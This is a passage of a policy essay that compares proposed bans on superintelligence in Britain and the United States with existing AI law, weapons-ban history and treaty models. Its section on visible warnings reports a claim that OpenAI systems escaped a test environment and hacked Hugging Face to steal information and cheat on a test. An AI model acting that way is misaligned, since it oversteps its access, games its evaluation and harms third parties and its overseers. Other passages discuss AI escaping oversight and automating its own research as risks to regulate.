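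Sobel had previously proposed a stricter definition in an amendment to another bill. That amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would need all three capabilities to meet the definition.

Because section 3 is so hard to apply, the draft relies in practice mainly on its rules for three kinds of precursors, which it treats as steps towards superintelligence.

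| Precursor | Examples the minister must list | Rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing power | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what purpose | Civil penalty, or two years in prison for hiding information |
| Skill | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, developing weapons or other high-risk technology | Developers take precautions against improving it | A fine that the minister sets by regulation |
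| Accelerant | AI that carries out AI research with little human direction | Nobody may pursue it | Life imprisonment |

The rules on computing power involve only monitoring, so a company could use as much as it liked provided its supplier kept records. The rules on skills go further into how companies train their models. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding a model for behaviour such as hacking, and watch for other abilities that could improve these skills.

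In addition to the fine for skipping those precautions, Section 7 makes it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop a superintelligence or help develop one. Work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as help. On a literal reading, a company that trained an AI agent to run an online business and reinvest the profits without supervision could be committing the most serious offence in the bill, because acquiring money independently is one of the listed skills. A court would also presume a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever a developer's work had materially improved such a skill.

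An individual could go to prison for life for these offences. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the model, its training data and the hardware destroyed. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. The prohibitions would bind the Crown, so the army and the intelligence services could not build a superintelligence either.

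ControlAI's draft still needs some corrections. The penalty for ignoring the precautions cites section 13(7), which sets when the minister reviews them, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. Skills and accelerants also have no legal effect until the minister lists them in regulations. The draft requires the minister to list them but sets no deadline.

### What the British bill would do abroad

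The offences apply only to work in the United Kingdom. A London company that trained its model in an American data centre could commit one if its staff did a substantial part of the technical or organisational work in the UK. A company that developed its system entirely in California could commit one only if it deployed or operated the system in the UK.

The treaty the minister would have to seek should include inspections and ways to induce other countries to join. To pursue this treaty, Britain would host or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months and work with its Five Eyes intelligence allies, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The draft does not name China, though the minister could invite it.

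These duties would make it harder for a reluctant minister to neglect the treaty, since each year's report to Parliament would have to describe the attempts to negotiate it. But a minister could hold two meetings a year without making progress. The draft also requires plans in case someone abroad builds a superintelligence anyway, and a rehearsal of those plans every six months.

### The American bill

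The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban any system that meets either of two definitions, one of which compares AI with people. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of their plans, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An AI that only equalled people would therefore no longer meet this definition.

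The other definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It resembles the British definition but is narrower, since a system might cripple one country's police without threatening humanity.

The bill would also immediately halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI.

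Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to operate.

The foreign policy clause commits the United States to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Export controls give this clause more force than the British duty to hold meetings, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and the US government could withhold them from foreign developers who need them.

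An earlier Sanders bill avoided the problem of defining superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would ban the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without protective laws of their own. Inspectors can recognise a data centre under construction much more easily than a superintelligence, but the moratorium would also block data centres intended for harmless uses.

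The September bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. President Trump told the UN that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Some people who favour regulation also think the bill goes too far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps even one lasting years, may be necessary. But he opposed a permanent, unilateral ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), which he wrote before the bill's full text came out.

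### Whether the American bill would ban today's AI

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill, which its sponsors presented as a ban on future machines, would also outlaw systems that companies already have. The libertarian magazine points to a clause on "superintelligence precursor" traits, which the bill describes as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of the six listed traits.

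The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify the system's own functions. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". If so, those models have two of the forbidden traits.

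Reason also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they had done. This objection is weak, because every weapons ban does the same. Belgium banned mines whether or not they had hurt anyone. The magazine's objection to the wording is stronger. A mine has few uses besides injuring people, but a model that can find weaknesses in software is also useful to people who fix them. The word "possess" might even cover someone who had downloaded such a model to a home computer. Reason adds that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

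The sponsors' early summary suggests they intended something milder. It said the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense if the only remedy were to destroy every model that had them. But a court would start from the text, and Reason's reading of it is probably right.

In November Casar proposed a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He called a "skinny bill" on it a priority for the next Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

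### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. It is directly binding in all 27 member states, so it works much like 27 identical national bans. As adopted, it prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses such as age, disability or poverty to cause significant harm
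- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by race, politics, religion or similar traits from their biometric data
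- identifying people by their faces in public in real time for the police, with exceptions such as searching for a missing child

Most of these rules forbid particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. An employer cannot use software to detect whether staff are angry, but a hospital can use the same software for medical reasons. A company that breaks the prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not provide for prison sentences. It applies to foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU, but not to military systems or to research before a system goes on the market. It does not require the EU to seek a worldwide ban on the eight practices.

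The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, was negotiating a treaty on AI at the same time. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council of Europe adopted its treaty on 17 May, four days before EU governments gave the Act their final approval. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September, five weeks after the Act entered into force. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it that day.

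The AI Act therefore came first by the usual measure, but it was not an early ban followed by a treaty. The convention's text was final before the Act became law, and the EU had helped negotiate it with the Act in mind. The convention also bans none of the eight practices. It sets out general principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and requires each member to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, so a country could join and comply without prohibiting anything. Members can choose how to apply it to private companies, and it does not cover national defence.

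American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI, but these mainly require transparency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law lets each company decide what risk is acceptable, so a company could release a very dangerous model if its published plan allowed it. New York's legislature came closer to a ban in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have stopped companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this rule.

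### Three hard cases

The table shows how each set of rules applies to a leading AI model of late 2026, a narrow system that designs pathogens, and a laboratory that uses AI to automate its own research.

| Rule | Leading model | Pathogen designer | Self-automating laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| British definition of superintelligence | Probably legal | Probably legal | Legal until it risks producing such a system |
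| British precursor rules | Legal to keep, risky to improve | Restricted if it works without real human direction | Illegal unless a person approves each stage |
| US comparison with human performance | Depends on which humans | Legal | Depends on the system |
| US test of ability to disempower humanity | Probably legal | Probably legal | Depends on the system |
| US precursor traits | Probably illegal | Illegal | Probably illegal |
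| EU prohibited practices | Legal unless someone uses it for one | Legal | Legal |

The British draft would restrict the leading model less than the American bill would. It restricts improvements in hacking and the other skills, so a company could keep its current model but would take a legal risk with the next version. The American bill compares models with humans, so its effect depends on which humans are used as the standard. Leading models already beat an average adult at many written tasks, and beat experts at some. They would probably fall short for now if the standard were the best specialist in every field.

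The pathogen designer would be dangerous without being superintelligent. It could not run a company or defeat the police, and training it might not take much computing power. In 2025 the Arc Institute released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion units of genetic text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of text, so Evo 2 needed 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a quarter of the American threshold for the pause. Evo 2 is a research tool, and its makers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but a malicious version could be just as small.

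The American list of traits would cover such a system because helping to design biological weapons is one of the traits. The British draft covers the system only if it can do the work "independently", with no meaningful human direction of the important steps. A biologist who chose the target and selected the best designs might provide enough direction to keep the system legal. Using it to make a weapon would still be a crime under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, but the bill would have failed to ban a tool that could make mass murder easier.

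The automated AI laboratory is the most pressing case because several companies are already close to having one. Anthropic's AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* OpenAI's systems were routinely finishing tasks that would take its staff days.

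The British draft's test for automated research is whether a person specified or approved the AI's plans before each material stage. High-level supervision probably isn't enough. But a laboratory could comply by having an employee approve every plan without reading it. Under the draft's rules on precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count. The draft has no such safeguard for automated research, which seems to be an oversight.

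The American trait describes what a system can do, regardless of how people use it. A company that owned a model able to automate AI research would break the law even if it told its staff never to use it for that. The alternative test, whether a model can "greatly accelerate" research, needs a numerical threshold. Anthropic has set one for its own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly caused by automation. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

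A court might find this hard to decide. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. But the estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company can take precautions based on evidence this uncertain, but it may not be enough to send anyone to prison.

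The reach of Casar's narrower ban would also depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute says that the term is often reserved for research with no human intervention, and that people at AI companies still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A ban based on that definition would therefore not affect any of these companies yet, and a company could stay legal by keeping a few humans involved. If Congress used the September bill's wording instead, Casar's ban would probably cover every leading developer.

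A limit on computing power is easier to check than any of these capabilities, much as an inspector can count the submunitions in a shell. The EU uses the same figure of 10²⁵ operations to decide which general-purpose models need extra safety testing. But dozens of models have exceeded this threshold, most of them quite safe, and better methods let developers achieve the same abilities with less computing power. The threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which systems to examine than which to ban.

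### The British government's preferred order

The British government refused to back Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. According to Figueiredo, the government said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower national security measures.

Ministers had earlier relied on laws Britain already had. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd said in November 2025 that the country should take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but that a range of existing rules applied to AI. When an MP asked for enforceable international standards in May 2026, a minister replied that regulations covered AI "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. These rules can deal with a harmful chatbot, but they do much less about a laboratory that does not release its most powerful system, the situation Sobel's bill was meant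 to address.

By the end of November the government was taking that case more seriously. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, reported Andy Burnham's warning that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction. Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

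Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September. In early 2006, Norway likewise preferred international action on cluster munitions before a national law.

Like Burnham, Sobel wants Britain to use its G20 presidency for AI safety. They disagree about what Britain should do before the talks begin, and perhaps about the purpose of the talks. Sobel's bill would have ministers seek a treaty banning superintelligence, but none of the compact's four announced subjects is a ban. A British law written to match the compact might not include one either.

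## The argument from weapons bans to AI bans, premise by premise

Sobel's bill and the Sanders-Casar bill both put a national ban before a treaty. The history of weapons bans supports that order only if five premises hold:

1. Early bans on weapons made treaties likelier.
2. They did so by routes that are also open to a law on AI.
3. Lawmakers can define the thing they want to ban.
4. The first country can bear the cost of going first.
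5. The treaty would work with the members it could get.

Someone could reject one of these five premises and still want a ban for domestic reasons, but the argument for a ban meant to lead to a treaty depends on all five. If each premise independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent. Supporters could fairly answer that a one-in-six chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth a great deal, provided that trying does not make the catastrophe more likely.

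### Whether early bans made treaties likelier

The best evidence that national bans can bring treaties sooner comes from the United States. The treaties that followed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and the 1992 nuclear testing law would probably have come later without them. Belgium's laws on landmines and cluster munitions encouraged campaigners but probably changed little else, and no treaty has followed its ban on depleted uranium.

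One treaty can also make a later one easier to achieve. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), which surveys attempts to limit weapons since ancient times, says the landmine treaty likely enabled the one on cluster munitions. A national law that helped bring about the first treaty, even slightly, might therefore deserve some credit for the second.

The American measures worked because the United States could have blocked both treaties and decided not to. Britain could not block a treaty on superintelligence, so its position is closer to Belgium's. The premise is fairly strong for the United States, possible for China and weak for everyone else. Sobel's supporters could reply that a small effect is enough if the law has few drawbacks, which makes the fourth premise especially important for them.

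### Whether an AI law could use the same routes

By banning landmines, Belgium could show other defence ministries that an army could manage without them. A country that banned superintelligence could not offer similar evidence, because every country already manages without it. The British rules on precursors might provide such evidence if companies obeyed them and stayed competitive, but it would take years to find out.

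Other routes look more open. A British or American statute would give foreign parliaments a text to copy and campaigners an example to cite. The most promising route is restricting supply. Insurgents can make landmines in a workshop, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can produce. A country in that supply chain could slow foreign developers even if their governments did not agree to a ban.

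Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions could introduce ministers to people who had lost legs, and they were asking armies to give up weapons of limited military value. AI campaigners lack these advantages, because AI has great commercial and military value and its worst harms are predictions. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of extracts, draws a similar contrast with nuclear weapons. The world had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city before governments debated how to control such weapons. More nuclear weapons also add little to a country's strength once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody yet knows where the strategic value of AI would level off.

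Some warnings are now visible. In PoliticsHome, Sobel describes how OpenAI systems escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the information they needed to cheat on the test. Such an incident is easier to explain to a minister than an argument about future machines, though it is hardly comparable to a minefield. States banned blinding lasers without waiting for victims, but no large industry depended on those lasers.

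Scharre and Lamberth summarise eight factors that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof identified as influencing whether weapons bans succeed. She based them on older weapons, so they may not predict what happens with AI. The table applies them roughly to landmines and superintelligence.

| Crootof's factor | Anti-personnel mines in 1997 | Superintelligence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary suffering | Favoured a ban | Hardly applies, as nobody predicts a particular kind of wound |
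| Indiscriminate harm | Favoured a ban | Favours a ban if the predictions are right |
| Military or strategic value | Modest for most armies | Potentially enormous |
| Unique abilities | Few, as armies had other ways to slow infantry | Perhaps many |
| A narrow, clear ban | Achieved, after long argument | Not yet achieved |
| Earlier rules to build on | The CCW's mine protocol | None that limit how capable AI may be |
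| Campaigns and public opinion | Strongly in favour | Increasingly in favour |
| Number and identity of supporters | Useful without the great powers | Needs the United States and China |

Public opinion is the most encouraging factor for AI campaigners. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But Crootof considers public opinion "far from decisive". She and another legal scholar, Sean Watts, agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. Watts adds that powerful states often try to restrain weapons that could upset the balance of power, but rarely succeed.

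States do sometimes give up useful weapons. Gas can help an army even when it kills nobody, because it forces enemy troops to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Scharre and Lamberth think most states have refrained from using it because of the suffering it causes and the fear that the enemy would reply in kind. A government that built a superintelligence would have to fear its own machine as well as its enemy's. That should give governments an even stronger reason for restraint, but only if they believe the warnings about superintelligence.

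### Whether lawmakers can define what they ban

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans on a weapon have usually worked better than rules about when armies may use it. "No gas" is easy to understand, and so is "no superintelligence". But they think "no AI" would be as unworkable as "no industrialization" would have been in the late nineteenth century. The landmine and cluster munition treaties also state a simple prohibition first and leave the complications to their definitions.

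Those definitions described weapons that armies already had. Lawmakers who try to define a new technology often guess wrong about how it will develop. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on new weapons work better when they are based on the weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol is, than on technical details. That lesson is hard to apply to superintelligence, because a company could build it by accident while trying to make a better assistant.

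A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, offers a way round this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would limit the computing power that developers could use for training, and anyone who exceeded the limit without permission would count as trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to test whether an AI was able to destroy humanity.

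Inspectors can check compliance with a limit on training compute, but the limit goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years. Their draft therefore lets a technical body lower the limits and bans research into more efficient training. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

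So lawmakers can define and ban large-scale training, but that training also produces many harmless systems. They would find it much harder to write a ban that covers a laboratory using its existing models to automate AI research. The MIRI draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI research very much, but by August 2026 that was no longer true at Anthropic.

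### What going first would cost

Belgium's main mine producer had gone bankrupt before parliament banned its product, whereas an AI ban in Britain and the United States would prohibit something that several of the world's richest companies are trying to build.

A national ban could push AI work abroad. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour warn that if the United States banned new data centres, American companies could build them in the United Arab Emirates or China, or put more effort into better algorithms. Although they write for ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, they call a data centre ban "unilateral disarmament". They think a country should ban superintelligence on its own, because it loses nothing by giving up a machine it could not control. But they think it should restrict precursors, such as data centres, only together with other countries, because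 precursors have many other military and economic uses.

ControlAI's British draft does not fully follow this advice. It would only monitor computing power, but it would ban automated AI research, a precursor of great commercial value, whatever other countries did. A company could move its researchers to California, and Britain would lose their work without making anyone safer. Leaving the United States would be harder, because the American government could also block the export of advanced chips.

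Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) that the main danger for the United States is that China would overtake it. He expects China to keep developing AI despite a US ban, so the ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risk. He also objects that AI's benefits are already tangible, while many of the worst risks are speculative. He would rather monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems, according to ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025).

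Castro is right that an American ban would not oblige China to stop, but it would probably slow China down. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs twelve months to catch up. Scher and colleagues give a lone American pause only about six months, roughly the size of the gap.

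A year of safety research might be very valuable. In Gan's example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for a year and 27 per cent if both do. These figures are not forecasts, and they assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other one's AI. Without that assumption, the chance is still 79 per cent after a joint pause of two years. Under a permanent ban, unlike these pauses, the leader would never restart. Gan also finds that some domestic limits make the leader's AI safer but raise the global risk, because they let the follower catch up when AI is already very powerful.

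A country could also go first with something less demanding than a ban. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that governments may find it more feasible to channel AI development than to restrict it, and that one country's safety research could make every country's practices safer. Other countries could adopt such research much more easily than a ban, but it would not stop a determined developer.

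### When going first pays: an invented example

Suppose two countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back, and points measure how good each outcome looks to a country's own government. If both hold back, each gets 4 points, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that holds back while the other races gets 0.

A cautious rival, which fears losing control of whatever it builds, would get 3 by racing alone, while an ambitious rival, which expects to win safely, would get 5.

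| Rival | Gets by racing alone | Gets by joining the ban | What it does | What the first country gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 4 | Joins | 4 |
| Ambitious | 5 | 4 | Races | 0 |

The first country does not know which rival it faces. If *p* is the chance that the rival is cautious, going first is worth 4*p* on average. If the alternative is that both countries race, which is worth 2, going first is better only when *p* is more than one half.

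Even a cautious rival needs to believe that the ban will last. If the first country repealed it after the rival had joined, the rival would get 0. Let *q* be the chance that the ban lasts. Joining is then worth 4*q* to the rival, while racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. The rival joins only if *q* is more than two thirds. A statute should be more likely to last than a president's promise, though a new Congress can repeal it.

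Waiting might also lead to something better than a race. If ordinary diplomacy had a one-in-four chance of persuading both countries to restrain themselves, waiting would be worth 2.5, and going first would be better only if *p* were above 62.5 per cent. This case most favours Burnham's preference for international principles before a British law.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a fuller model, in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In one case, two countries are equally advanced, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about who will win. The model's formulas imply that a country will then match its rival's pause if it thinks losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if that ratio is at least about 8.9. Between those figures, a joint pause and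 a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. A national ban could do the most good in this range, by convincing the rival that the country means to stop.

If one country is well ahead, it may want to pause, while the country behind may see its chance and race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that cooperation becomes more stable when governments believe the risks of haste outweigh the advantage of being first. A government cannot use any of these models to find out what its rival believes.

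### Whether the treaty would work with the members it could get

Des Browne was defence secretary when Britain agreed to ban cluster munitions in 2008. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. Such a technology would threaten the sovereignty of every country, including the one that built it, so in principle all of them should be able to agree on a ban. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries to ban it globally.

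His argument is sound if superintelligence really would be uncontrollable, but governments act on what they believe. President Trump sees superintelligence as a race to be won, and Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warning about losing to China. A government that expects to keep control of its own AI has a reason to race. Even a government that doubts it can keep control may race, because it would rather take the risk itself than leave it to a rival.

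Chinese views are hard to judge. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that China is concentrating on practical uses such as robots and drones and does not really believe in superintelligence. But the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, another critic of unilateral bans, cited that plan as evidence that a pause would give China an enormous advantage.

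Roussel and colleagues think governments are starting to agree with Browne. They cite expert warnings, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes that followed. But none of these required a government or company to stop anything, so they are weak evidence that a major power would accept a ban.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues treat the United States and China as essential to a treaty and make them the first members of the council that would run it. Unless those two countries enforced their agreement globally, another developer would catch up in a couple of years. Members would offer other countries security and access to permitted AI, and put economic pressure on those that refused to join. They would also deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb a project that was trying to build a superintelligence.

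Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. This limit is a tenth of the threshold in the American bill, and would cover the DNA model Evo 2 unless the technical body exempted it. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in person. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

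To find hidden chips, members would use sales records, satellite images and data on electricity use, interview researchers, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. If the council called for an inspection, a country would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours. But the council would need consensus to call for one, so as drafted the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. Both would still have their own intelligence services, and either could leave if it suspected the other. A country that left would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. The countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty faced no comparable penalty. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

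Such a treaty might also become harder to sustain over time. In Gan's model, chips continue to accumulate while development is paused, so a country that cheated could catch up faster. The trailing country would need twelve months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. The other side would have less time to respond, so it would need more intensive and expensive monitoring. In his main example, voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The MIRI draft lets chip production continue, so it would face the same problem.

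The fifth premise is therefore true only of a treaty that includes the United States and China. A hundred other countries might sign a treaty without them after a British ban, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, but most of the danger would remain.

### Who could go first

An American ban would have the greatest effect because it would stop many of the leading developers and leave Chinese companies with fewer discoveries to copy. It would also remove China's best reason for racing. But the United States has the most to lose if China does not follow, and Congress is unlikely to pass the September bill.

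China could answer the strongest American objection by going first. Because it is behind, it would give up less, at least if its leaders really care more about applications. American officials might dismiss the offer for that reason. They would also find it hard to verify, an objection the Reagan administration raised when Gorbachev paused nuclear tests.

A ban would put some British research jobs at risk, including at London-based Google DeepMind, but Britain is not competing with China for the lead in AI. It also has an AI Security Institute with technical expertise and will chair the G20 in 2027. These advantages would help it host negotiations, as Canada and Norway did without statutory bans of their own. A British ban might add some credibility, but hosting would probably matter more.

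Countries in the chip supply chain can do more than set an example. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japanese companies supply other essential tools, and Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. The Netherlands or Japan could refuse to supply any country that allowed the development of superintelligence, which would affect developers whether or not their governments were persuaded by the example. But both countries depend on the United States for their defence and are very unlikely to cut it off. Their refusal would also not affect the chips that companies already own.

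Supply limits can also harm the country that imposes them. Brookings' *If Superintelligence Isn't Imminent, the Trump Administration May Be Right to Loosen* cites research showing that poorly designed export controls have often weakened the technological lead they were meant to protect.

The United States and China could avoid the problem of going first by passing matching laws at the same time. That would require much of the trust and negotiation a treaty needs, but each legislature could see the other's draft law before voting.

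### How to write a law that might lead to a treaty

A country can lower its risk by making part of its law depend on what other countries do. In the invented example, suppose the law let the first country resume racing if its rival did not join, which raised its payoff in that case from 0 to 1. Going first would then be worthwhile when *p* was more than one third, rather than more than one half. The clause would not worry a cautious rival, because only the rival's own racing could trigger it.

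To avoid the flaw in the 1992 nuclear testing law, the clause should specify which countries' conduct matters, who decides whether they have broken the condition, and how the ban can be restored.

Leahy and Alfour prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. No country then has to go first, but every country could pass a law with that condition and wait indefinitely for the others. Their distinction between superintelligence and its precursors suggests a compromise, in which a country bans superintelligence immediately and restricts the most valuable precursors only when named rivals do the same. The country would give up little by banning superintelligence first, but the ban would also be weaker evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices.

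Other governments also need a definition they can reuse. The British draft defines superintelligence by the harm it could do to British security and institutions, so treaty negotiators would have to rewrite it. The American and MIRI definitions refer to humanity and would need less adaptation. Any of these definitions would be more useful with limits that inspectors can measure, like the conditions on number and weight in the cluster munition treaty, and a procedure for updating those limits.

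A duty to negotiate should be specific enough for parliament to tell whether the government has tried. The duty in the British draft would be stronger if it named the countries to approach, including China, and required the government to publish a draft treaty by a fixed date.

An expiry date would make a ban easier to pass and force lawmakers to revisit its technical limits. Parliament could remove the expiry date later, as Belgium's did for landmines. For AI, a short ban could be self-defeating, because a rival might wait for it to end. It would be safer to require regular reviews and keep the ban in force unless parliament voted to end it.

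Lawmakers could also say in advance what would justify lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest a record of solving safety problems over several years, broad agreement that the methods work, and a cautious joint project under global monitoring. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become much more powerful than any of its members.

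Limits on investment might be as weak against AI developers as they probably were against the largest makers of cluster munitions, because developers could raise money in other countries. Controls on chips and computing services would be harder to avoid. A law could stop domestic suppliers from serving anyone abroad who was building a prohibited system, but exempt countries that passed an equivalent ban. Unlike Belgium's landmine law, this would give other countries a practical reason to follow.
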